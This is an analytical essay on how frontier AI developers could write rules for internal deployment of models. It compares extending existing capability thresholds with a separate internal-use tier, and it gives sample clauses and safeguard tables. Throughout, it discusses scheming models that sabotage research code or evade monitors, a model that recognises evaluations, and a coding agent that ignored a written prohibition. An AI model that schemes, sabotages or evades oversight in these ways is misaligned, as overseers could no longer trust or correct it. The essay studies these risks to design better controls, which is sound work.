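Stein-Perlman also objects that only the cyber category clearly triggers misalignment safeguards, and he suspects that even there the rule may apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. He tentatively wishes that internal deployment of a model at High self-improvement triggered these safeguards too. The passage on long-range autonomy could extend a misalignment report to all three categories, but Stein-Perlman says in a footnote that this is unclear, partly because OpenAI doesn't say when it will measure long-range autonomy. He is right that the text is too weak to rely on, because OpenAI calls the report a "potential" response and so could skip it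 without breaking its framework.

Of Stein-Perlman's objections, the most serious for internal use is that some of OpenAI's suggested tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. These tests look at how a model behaves during testing or how earlier models behaved in use. A scheming model could take harmful actions so rarely that none happen during testing.

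This objection is stronger against the claims about the model's values and obedience than against those about monitoring and restricted access, because testers can use a deliberately hostile agent to check whether the monitor catches it, without relying on the real model to reveal its intentions. Stein-Perlman accepts that the monitoring and access claims could be good, though he expects OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. A drafter could therefore require evidence about monitoring or restricted access for every internal deployment of an autonomous model, and treat evidence of good behaviour as additional support.

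Stein-Perlman also criticises the lack of a safety buffer, a margin for abilities the tests didn't reveal. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has since partly addressed this. It refers to "appropriate safety margins", without giving their size, and says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

### The case for using existing levels

Adding internal-use requirements to existing levels reduces the amount of testing needed. A developer already has to test whether a model has reached the cyber threshold before release, and an internal-use rule can rely on the same result if the developer runs the test earlier. If staff want to use ten new checkpoints a month, a separate tier could require ten extra rounds of tests and ten extra decisions. Developers under pressure might run those tests badly or skip them. OpenAI also expects that it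 can reuse many safeguards across deployments, so work on an internal monitor could later support the case for release.

A single vocabulary makes the rules easier to follow. An engineer who learns that a model is High in cybersecurity can look up all the resulting requirements in one row. OpenAI already has a second vocabulary in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document reuses much of that framework's wording. But the cyber capability that the Preparedness Framework calls High is Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework. A separate internal tier would give staff a third label to learn.

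The design also avoids arguments about which classification applies, because the advisory group makes a single finding that determines all the duties. With two classifications, a model could be High in cybersecurity and still belong to the lowest internal tier. The drafter would then have to say which rule takes precedence, and a team in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

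A framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds can be changed quickly. Google DeepMind changed the scope of its internal-use rule by replacing "large scale" with "high-risk" and adding a definition, without changing its AI R&D thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework also tied safeguards to capability thresholds, so Anthropic could have added internal-use requirements in the same way.

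### When existing thresholds are too high or measure the wrong thing

These advantages depend on the thresholds suiting internal use, and many don't. A model meets OpenAI's High cyber threshold only if it can automate attacks or the discovery of useful vulnerabilities. Stein-Perlman notes that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. Similarly, inside a company, a model that cannot complete an attack alone might still be able to weaken a monitoring script while fixing a bug, and the High threshold would not cover it.

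Google DeepMind's framework considers the risk from a model below every threshold acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is a fair inference if the thresholds cover every important route to harm. If they leave one out, Google DeepMind would be accepting the model's risk without anyone having examined that route. A drafter can avoid this by writing that a model below every threshold triggers no additional duties "under this section", which leaves room for other rules.

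Other thresholds measure capabilities that have little to do with the risks of internal use. A model's ability to help a novice make a known pathogen, for example, is almost no evidence of whether it will follow instructions while editing research code. Adding an internal monitoring rule to that threshold would cover some models that are harmless in internal use and miss others that are dangerous.

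The AI R&D thresholds measure something more relevant, but some of them measure it too late for a rule that requires approval before internal deployment. A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Staff would have to use the model heavily inside the company before anyone could show that it had reached this level.

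OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar problem. One of its two indicators is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, at a pace that OpenAI can sustain for several months. If "several months" means twelve weeks, OpenAI could produce three generations of models before it could confirm from this indicator that it should have halted. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but it is also extremely hard to meet.

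A drafter can fix some of these problems without creating a separate tier. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels so that it has time to prepare. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and makes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold. A drafter could apply the internal-use requirements once a model reaches the alert threshold, and require the approver to record the reasons for any change to that threshold.

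A forecast can also be a trigger. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before it makes a formal finding. The invented clause from earlier could include this sentence:

> A model counts as AI R&D Level 2 if the developer's tests cannot rule out that it has reached that level, or if the developer forecasts that it will within three months.

This covers the weeks when staff are using a model that nobody has fully assessed. But it also creates an incentive to forecast optimistically, so someone outside the research team should do the forecasting.

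A faster method is to compare models with a known one. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is one of its existing models. Staff can apply this requirement without waiting for a finding on whether a model is High or Critical. But "Sol capability" is unclear for a model that is better than Sol at programming and worse at everything else, and an outsider may not know how capable Sol is.

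The most thorough fix is to add a lower level that directly measures the danger from internal use, as Google DeepMind did for stealth. The new level still belongs to the extended-level design because it fits into the existing process and also applies to external deployment. But it avoids less of the extra testing, since the company must also test for stealth and situational awareness. A company that needs several such levels will end up doing most of the testing that a separate tier would require.

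Even a well-chosen lower level applies only once a model is capable enough to reach it. A developer might give a model below that level control of thousands of agents and stop reviewing their work. The extended-level design would impose no duties in this case, because it makes duties stricter for risky uses only after a model has reached a threshold.

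## Drafting a separate internal-use tier

A separate tier can cover risky uses of weak models, because its obligations can depend on what staff do with a model as well as on what the model can do. But the drafter has to write much more from scratch. A complete tier needs a trigger, its own capability thresholds, graded obligations, an approver, and a rule for leaving the tier.

### What each part does

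The trigger is the event that obliges someone to classify a model. A request for access works well because it leaves a record. The end of training is a poor trigger because a team can use checkpoints for weeks while the training run stays open. The trigger also has to apply more than once, because a model that began by answering questions in a chat window may be editing shared code a month later, which would make its original classification out of date.

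Capability thresholds determine how strict the duties are. Inside a company, the relevant abilities are how long a task the model can finish alone, how much AI research it can do, and whether it can get past the controls staff rely on. The last of these depends on the controls as well as the model, so a model could fall below the threshold without changing if the developer improves its monitor. That is reasonable because the danger has fallen too, but staff must repeat the test whenever they change the monitor.

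A single grade of obligations would be either too heavy for a coding assistant or too light for a model that rebuilds the training system. More grades fit the risks better, but they also add boundaries for people to dispute.

The approver should be someone who gains nothing from an early start, which usually rules out the head of the team that wants the model. The rule should also specify what happens if the approver doesn't answer, because otherwise a team may treat a week of silence as permission.

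A rule for when a model leaves the tier has to cover several situations. If staff have stopped using the model, the developer only needs to check that nobody still has access. If a new test suggests that the model belongs in a lower grade, the developer should treat the result with some suspicion, because the model may have recognised the test. Public release shouldn't end the duties, because staff go on using a released model, often with more access than any customer has.

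### An example with two grades

The following tier is invented, and its numbers are placeholders. It uses the earlier definition of covered internal use:

> 1. Before staff begin a covered internal use of a model, give the model new access, or replace it with a newer checkpoint, the Evaluation Team must assign the use to a grade or record that it falls below Grade 1.
> 2. A use is in Grade 1 if the model can finish at least 20 of 40 fixed software tasks that each take an engineer about a day, or if agents based on the model will run for more than 10,000 agent-hours in a week. Staff must keep the weights under Security Standard 2, run a monitor on every action the model takes with tools, and name a person who can stop the work at any hour. The Head of Security must approve the use.
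> 3. A use is in Grade 2 if the model can finish at least 10 of 20 fixed research tasks that each take a researcher about two weeks; if the monitor misses more than 5 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers tell the model to attempt; or if the model will be able to change code that trains or monitors models. Staff must meet the Grade 1 duties and keep the weights under Security Standard 3. A person must review every change the model makes to such code before the change takes effect. The Chief Safety Officer must approve a safety case for the use.
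> 4. Approval lasts six months in Grade 1 and three months in Grade 2. A request not answered within ten days is denied.
> 5. A use leaves the tier when staff end it and withdraw the model's access. It moves to a lower grade only if people outside the team that uses the model repeat every test. External release does not change the grade.
> 6. Duties that other sections of this framework set for the same model also apply.

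Suppose a model finishes 26 of the software tasks and 7 of the research tasks, and the monitor misses 3 of its 100 acts of sabotage. A team that wants the model to fix bugs on the company's website needs Grade 1 approval. If the team later wants the same model to edit the monitor's code, the use moves to Grade 2. A model that finishes only five software tasks still enters Grade 1 if staff run 100 copies around the clock, because the copies use 16,800 agent-hours a week (100 × 24 × 7).

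The developer grades each use separately because one model may do both harmless and dangerous work. This spares the harmless work from the strictest duties, but it requires more classifications than grading each model once. The developer can limit the number with class approvals and a default level for untested checkpoints, both described earlier.

Test results near a threshold are less certain than the text makes them look. A monitor that misses 8% of sabotage on average would pass the 100-act test about 18% of the time. If the team may run the test three times and keep the best result, the monitor's chance of passing rises to about 45%. The drafter should therefore require staff to pool the results of all attempts.

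### Stages based on where a model is used

OpenAI's November 2026 post describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each next stage, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI's main safeguards differ by stage. During research, it relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. In internal deployment, the model works outside the sandbox and can act directly on the company's systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic safeguards and monitoring. After external release, it also investigates suspicious users, who may try to make the model cause harm.

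Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. Replays test the model on the kind of work staff will give it, but old records cannot include tasks that only the new model can do.

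OpenAI also applies the same classifiers to internal use as to public use. These programs detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which reduces some of the danger from employees that the April 2025 safeguard table does not address. Once staff begin work, OpenAI monitors everything the model produces, looking especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised destinations.

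This arrangement has duties designed for internal use and a clear trigger, which is staff taking a model out of isolation. The internal stage has no capability threshold of its own above which the duties become stricter. OpenAI can still apply stricter tests to a stronger model, and its Preparedness Framework still sets the High and Critical thresholds. A drafter who wanted to turn the stage into a complete tier would need to add capability thresholds to the stage itself.

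The drafter also needs to consider who approves decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" check them at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. A binding tier would replace "may" with "must", at least for the riskiest uses. OpenAI may tighten this rule itself. In September, it said it was working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company accepts slower releases as a result of demanding stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

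### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic's trial rule covers only one kind of internal use. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

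In passages quoted in Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The proposal responds to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which Amodei describes as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he says AI cannot yet do. The waiting period would draw a line between these two ends.

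Both versions refer to capability, but neither sets a fixed level. "Advances the frontier" compares a new model with existing ones, so the rule could miss a very capable model that only equals its predecessor. The phrase also leaves open whose frontier counts. If a competitor already has a stronger model, a new Claude might beat every earlier Claude without advancing the industry's frontier. A drafter could avoid this ambiguity by writing "any model that scores higher than the developer's own best model on the following tests". "Significantly greater" sets a higher bar, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is significant.

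The exit rule is simple because the ban expires after a set time, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. If Mythos Preview's training had ended on 24 February, when staff received access, a 14-day ban would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published the system card. A 60-day ban would have lasted until 25 April. Under either ban, staff could have used the model from the first day for any work other than capability research.

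Amodei's other legislative proposals cover internal use more fully. Companies would have to assess safety, alignment and security risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous releases or deployments. The authorities could also block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

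These proposals are closer to a complete tier than the 14-day rule is, because they include a trigger before internal use and an outside body with power to refuse. But Amodei calls them an early outline, and the limits still need to be defined. The principle about capability limits also resembles the extended-level design. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested checkpoints in his September essay. Once a model reached a defined capability threshold, it would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance or be deployed. A company could attach that requirement to a threshold it already has.

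Anthropic has begun some of this work voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The postponement is evidence that a developer under heavy competition can delay internal use, though it doesn't show that the developer would do so whenever a written rule required it.

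The newsletter thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify one that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. It also asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough. A separate tier has the same weakness if its approver only checks that a safety case exists. The sample tier should therefore let the Chief Safety Officer order new tests before deciding.

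### Objections to the waiting period

Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of full self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even on these generous assumptions, the rule adds only 84 days (6 × 14). He thinks Anthropic should consider abandoning the project, and he criticises Amodei for making the longer wait depend on competitors doing the same.

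*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time.

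According to The Straits Times, Amodei responds that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He says Anthropic may lengthen the delay over time. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A 14-day wait would probably do little to postpone superintelligence, as the critics say, though the exact figures depend on uncertain forecasts. A company may still want the wait so that it can find faults in a model before the model changes the code that will train its successor. What staff do during the wait then matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI discovered new failures in its long-running model only through limited internal use, so leaving a model idle for two weeks would reveal little. A drafter could require monitored use on other work during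 the wait, followed by a review of everything the monitor flagged.

Gould and Bostock's explanation raises a harder problem. If this kind of rule restricts only the newest model, staff can give the same research to the previous one, which may be nearly as capable. A tier with fixed thresholds would restrict both.

The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research, and that outsiders cannot see whether the company observes the 14 days. Safety work can be hard to distinguish from capability research even in good faith. For example, an engineer might use the new model to correct errors in alignment training data, and the corrected data might also make the next model better at programming.

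One possible reply is that independent evaluators inside the company could check, and Amodei's proposed law would require companies to admit them. thezvi warns that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised. A drafter can reduce the need for trust by barring the new model from capability research code until the wait ends. If a team wants an exemption, someone outside that team should approve it and record the reason. *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a practical reason for such controls. One of its author's coding agents twice ignored a written prohibition, and he has more trust in restrictions built into the software.

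Some objections concern the proposed law more than any company's own rules. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei gives officials great power without explaining who will keep them in check, and that established companies will write the rules. The outlet also points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a company's lead. Amodei argues that voluntary action is not enough and that the requirements must eventually bind all frontier developers. A legally required wait would at least keep a cautious company from falling behind its domestic rivals, whereas a company that writes its own tier has no such protection and will be tempted to shorten the wait.

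### Access tiers for people

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 report from Apollo Research, uses "tier" to classify people by their access to a model, whereas the grades in the sample tier classify uses. The report recommends internal usage policies that determine who can use a highly advanced model and under what conditions, with access based on necessity and possibly security clearance. For example, one engineer might be allowed to ask the model questions, while another could let it change training code.

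Apollo Research combines internal usage policies with the extended-level approach, treating the policies as an addition to a developer's existing framework. It recommends that developers expand that framework to cover internal deployment explicitly, test models for scheming before internal use, and adopt suitable controls.

It proposes an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would supervise decisions and enforce the framework and the usage policies through technical monitoring and human review. Selected staff and government agencies would receive a system card before internal deployment. A dedicated team would know more about internal use than a committee that mainly considers releases, but a small developer may not have enough independent people for both bodies.

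The report limits its scope to "highly advanced frontier AI systems with broad capabilities". This phrase describes the models that concern Apollo Research, but an engineer could not use it as a test. According to the report, small, specialised systems will probably pose less risk, with exceptions such as the models that monitor other models. This exception matters for any tier whose thresholds measure general ability, because a monitoring model might fail every software task in the sample tier, yet a fault in it could leave thousands of agents unsupervised. The drafter could require Grade 2 approval before staff replace a monitoring model.

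The table below compares the arrangements with the parts of a complete tier.

| Part | OpenAI's stages | Anthropic's 14-day rule | Amodei's proposed law | Apollo Research's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff take a model out of isolation | Training of a new frontier model ends | A company plans to train or internally deploy a frontier model | A company plans internal use of a highly advanced model |
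| Own capability threshold | None | Only a comparison with existing models | Limits still to be defined | A general description of scope |
| Obligations | Differ by stage | One ban, with exemptions | Risk assessment, testing and a wait before research use | Differ by a person's access tier, alongside tests and controls |
| Approver | Safety review, which the advisory group may check | None announced | Authorities with power to block a model | A dedicated team and board |
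| Rule for leaving | Safety review before external deployment | 14 days pass | For the wait, 60 to 90 days pass unless an agency extends it | None in the main recommendations |

None of these is a complete separate tier. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks compared earlier don't contain one either, because both attach their internal-use rules to capability levels that also govern other stages. A drafter can borrow, for example, OpenAI's trigger and tests and Apollo Research's oversight bodies, but will still have to write measurable thresholds and connect them to grades.

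### Why internal use may deserve its own tier

A separate tier lets the developer choose thresholds for the harms that internal use can cause. *AI Behind Closed Doors* particularly emphasizes the risk that a company could unknowingly use a scheming model to automate AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers. To assess that risk, the developer needs to know whether the model could sabotage research code and whether the monitor would notice, and the sample tier includes both questions explicitly.

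The duties can also reflect the safeguards that work inside a company. OpenAI's stages show how much those safeguards change when a model leaves the sandbox. Isolation can keep a model in training away from the company's source code, but it helps little once staff want the model to edit that code. Someone who starts with an external misuse standard and adds internal use later may keep safeguards aimed at customers and overlook the permissions that matter most for staff use.

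Duties in a separate tier apply even if a model's release is a long way off or never happens. Apollo Research expects a growing number of the most advanced systems to be used only internally, possibly permanently. A company has a commercial reason to do this if a private model helps it improve faster than its competitors, but it would then have no customers to report problems with the model.

A requirement attached to an existing level can also avoid that delay, as long as the drafter writes "before internal deployment". The stronger argument for a separate tier is that staff can change the risk without changing the model. In August, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. Risk also grows when staff give an existing model more access or stop reviewing its work. The sample tier requires a new classification when the model's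 access changes. A drafter could also cover a gradual loss of supervision by adding any reduction in human review to the trigger.

### The cost of a second classification

Every new threshold needs tests, and the tests go out of date. In the sample tier, a new model might finish all 40 software tasks within a year. The score could then no longer distinguish between frontier models, and the Evaluation Team would have to write harder tasks. Tests need replacing sooner as progress speeds up. The Straits Times reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The extended-level design also needs new tests, but a separate tier adds a second set to maintain.

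Some tests may also become less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises the sample tier's sabotage test might behave differently during real work. Both designs have this problem, but the separate tier uses such tests to sort every internal use, so one misleading result could put many uses in the wrong grade.

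Existing levels measure some of what the new tier would measure. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. It placed both models at Critical in cybersecurity. Under the sample tier, Sol might finish too few research tasks to reach Grade 2. If it also passed the sabotage test, it would enter Grade 1 for ordinary work. An engineer would then see the lower internal grade on a model with the highest cybersecurity classification.

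A drafter could correct this by placing every model with Critical cyber capability in Grade 2. That would be sensible, but the internal tier would then partly depend on the thresholds it was meant to avoid. If the drafter has to add many such links, extending the existing levels would be simpler.

Parallel rules can also diverge. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in effect has one document for the law and another "for real". Something similar could happen if a developer's staff treated one classification as a formality. To prevent this, one office could maintain both classifications and publish them together, though this would add to its work.

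Finally, staff may disagree about which rule governs a model. Under the sample tier, both sets of duties apply, which is clearer than "the stricter rule applies" when the duties differ in kind. For example, if one rule requires human review of all agent actions and a security rule allows only three people to see the project's code, neither is simply stricter than the other. The three people could review the actions themselves, but they might not have time.

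In such a case, the work should stop until someone with authority over both rules decides how to meet them. If the Chief Safety Officer runs the internal tier and another executive runs security, the framework has to name a person above both. It should also require that person to record the decision, because another team will probably face the same conflict and should not have to argue it again.

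## Fitting each design to paired security and deployment safeguards

In either design, the internal-use rules have to go in the same safeguard table as older rules about theft and outside misuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, is an example of such a table. Version 3.0 replaced its structure on 24 February 2026 with one based on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

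### The paired table in version 2.2

Each ASL had a Security Standard and a Deployment Standard, and a threshold could require an upgrade to only one of them. Every model started at ASL-2. The table below groups Anthropic's version 2.2 requirements by type of safeguard.

| Threshold | Security Standard | Deployment Standard | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3: significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None specified |
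| CBRN-4: substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | None specified |
| AI R&D-4: full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work at Anthropic | ASL-3 | No upgrade specified | Affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 | No upgrade specified | Affirmative case expected |

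CBRN-3 required both the deployment and security standards because an attacker could get the model's help either by misusing it as a customer or by stealing its weights.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard but no upgrade to the Deployment Standard. Instead, it promised an affirmative case, which is similar to a safety case. In this document, the company would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The evidence could cover the model's capabilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

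In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that the threats at this threshold "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems that sabotage the company from inside. The affirmative case therefore addressed the main danger in that row, and the Security Standard a secondary one. But Anthropic didn't specify in the row whether the case had to be ready before staff used the model. Adding "before covered internal use" would have settled this.

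Anthropic never had to apply that row to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In practice, the comparison with Opus 4.5 triggered much of the work that the threshold was supposed to trigger.

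The table had no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep studying and set no threshold or required safeguards for it. Adding internal-use requirements only to the existing rows would therefore have provided no rule for a model that could break into the company's own systems.

### Why the two columns behave differently inside a company

Security safeguards apply as soon as weights exist, whatever staff do with the model. Version 2.2 set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it, which makes sense because a thief can copy weights that nobody is using. Security work may have to start even before the weights exist. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of model weights.

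Many deployment safeguards are defences against hostile outsiders. For example, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to conduct red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as real attackers would, and to quickly fix jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. The standard also covered employees, but for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring instead of intensive red-teaming. Anthropic also considered meeting the Security Standard enough to continue training, even if the Deployment Standard was not ready.

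Some protections may not exist inside the company. Researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the public version's guardrails, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out. Weight security can cover both versions if the developer treats the variant as part of the same model.

Google DeepMind gives a similar explanation in a footnote. Its deployment safeguards for AI R&D differ from those for misuse because different kinds of deployment could lead to severe harm in each case, while protecting the weights from theft and unauthorised changes generally helps with both. A drafter adding internal use can therefore usually keep the security column as it is, but has to rethink the deployment column.

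A third column makes that easier. OpenAI already groups its safeguards into those against malicious users, those against a misaligned model, and security controls. Safeguards against a misaligned model matter most inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that some kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use than in internal use.

One measure can work against several of the threats in the three columns. Anthropic's report lists weight security, along with sandboxing and code review, among the measures that block harmful actions in internal use. In August 2026, Anthropic also said it would block outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduce the number of human and automated accounts with access to weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Both changes make it harder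 for an outsider to steal the weights and for a model to escape.

A drafter should list a shared measure in each column that relies on it, because each threat needs its own test. For example, a network block that stops a hired team of hackers might not stop a model that works inside the network all day and knows which services are out of date.

The ASL-3 Security Standard in Version 2.2 is a good example of this difference. It covered insiders without access to the systems that process weights, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access permanently or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so these employees did not significantly change the risk. That argument doesn't apply well to agents, because a developer might give thousands of them the access that only a few trusted employees used to have.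 A standard that excludes insiders with this access gives little assurance about the agents.

### One function for both designs

A safeguard table can be written as a function. Its inputs are the model's capability level and the context of use, and its output is the set of required safeguards:

> f(level, context) = (security, misuse safeguards, misalignment safeguards)

For a model at CBRN-3, version 2.2 gave roughly these results:

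- In training, the function returned ASL-3 security and nothing else.
- In internal use, it returned ASL-3 security, access controls and monitoring.
- In general release, it returned ASL-3 security and the full ASL-3 Deployment Standard, including red-teaming.

Security is the same in all three contexts, so it depends only on the level. The misuse safeguards depend on both inputs.

OpenAI has used both inputs too, requiring the same safeguard in more contexts for a stronger model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that for Astra, which is stronger than Sol, OpenAI extended its August 2026 monitoring rule from reinforcement learning and evaluations to all inference with tools, that is, whenever the model runs with access to tools.

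We can also use the function to state exactly when the two designs differ. Let E(m) be model m's level on the existing tests, and let I(m) be its grade on a separate set of internal tests. The duties for internal use depend on E(m) in the extended-level design and on I(m) in the separate-tier design.

Suppose the thresholds coincide, so that every model at Level 1 is in Grade 1, every model at Level 2 is in Grade 2, and so on. The drafter can then copy each grade's duties into the row for the matching level without changing any model's duties, so the second set of tests only adds work. The same is true whenever a fixed rule h turns levels into grades, so that I(m) = h(E(m)) for every model m, even if the numbers differ. For example, if Levels 1 and 2 always lead to Grade 1, the drafter copies the Grade 1 duties into both rows.

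The designs differ when two models share a level but belong to different grades. Suppose models P and Q are both at Cyber Level 3, and their scores on the sample tier's software and research tasks are the same and put both in Grade 1. The monitor misses 3 of 100 acts of sabotage by P and 12 of 100 by Q. The sample tier allows five misses, so Q moves to Grade 2 and needs an approved safety case. An extended-level table has only one row for Cyber Level 3, so the same requirements apply to both models.

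A drafter can make a separate tier reproduce any extended-level table by using the existing levels as grades. When the thresholds differ, a separate tier can also express what the extended-level design cannot.

A defender of the extended-level design has two good replies. The first is that a single duty can affect models differently. If the Cyber Level 3 row requires a monitor that catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage, staff can start using P immediately but must improve the monitor before they use Q. This works when the developer wants a minimum standard, but not when it wants different safeguards for Q, such as human review. If the row also requires a person to review every change when the monitor misses more than five acts, it contains a second threshold, and the drafter has started to build a tier inside the table.

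The other reply is to split the levels until the same duties apply to every model in a row. This always works in principle, but the table can become large. Four levels and three grades, for example, give 12 possible combinations, while two separate lists need only seven entries. Separate lists are easier to read if the level and the grade add duties independently of each other.

Sometimes two capabilities together require a safeguard that neither requires alone, as with OpenAI's concern about High cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy. Simply adding together the duties from two lists can't produce that safeguard, so in either design the drafter has to add a row for the combination.

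This comparison grades each model once, while the sample tier also grades each use, which matters for weak models. An extended-level table could cover them with a row for "any model below Level 1", but the duties in that row would depend only on the context. If a drafter filled the row with several kinds of risky use, it would function as a separate tier.

### A sample table for each design

The two tables below are invented and reuse the earlier sample clauses. "Bio Level 3" is a new level for a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon. In both tables, security safeguards apply as soon as weights exist, misalignment safeguards apply before covered internal use, and Misuse Standard 3 applies before external deployment.

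The extended-level design puts all the duties in the rows for existing levels:

| Capability level | Security | Misuse | Misaligned model used internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Level 3 | Security Standard 3 | Misuse Standard 3; access controls and a log for staff use | None |
| Cyber Level 3 | Security Standard 3 | Misuse Standard 3 | No access to production systems; a monitor on every agent session |
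| AI R&D Level 2 | Security Standard 3 | None | A monitor that catches at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage; written approval |

In the separate-tier design, the levels keep the first two columns, and the third comes from the internal grade:

| Classification | Security | Misuse | Misaligned model used internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Level 3 | Security Standard 3 | Misuse Standard 3; access controls and a log for staff use | See grade |
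| Cyber Level 3 | Security Standard 3 | Misuse Standard 3 | See grade |
| AI R&D Level 2 | Security Standard 3 | None | See grade |
| Internal Grade 1 | Security Standard 2 | None | A monitor on every tool action; a named person who can stop the work |
| Internal Grade 2 | Security Standard 3 | None | Grade 1 duties; human review of changes to training or monitoring code; an approved safety case |

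The staff log in the Bio Level 3 row is adapted from version 2.2, which used access controls and monitoring where red-teaming made little sense. The log belongs in the misuse column because it guards against misuse by employees. The drafter should state that it applies from the first internal use, or staff may assume that it starts at release, like the other safeguards in the column.

A model at Bio Level 3 might be able to finish only five of the 40 software tasks, and a few staff might use it without giving it any special access. For this model, both tables require protecting the weights and recording who uses it, and neither requires a monitor for sabotage. This seems right, since the model is dangerous mainly as a source of advice.

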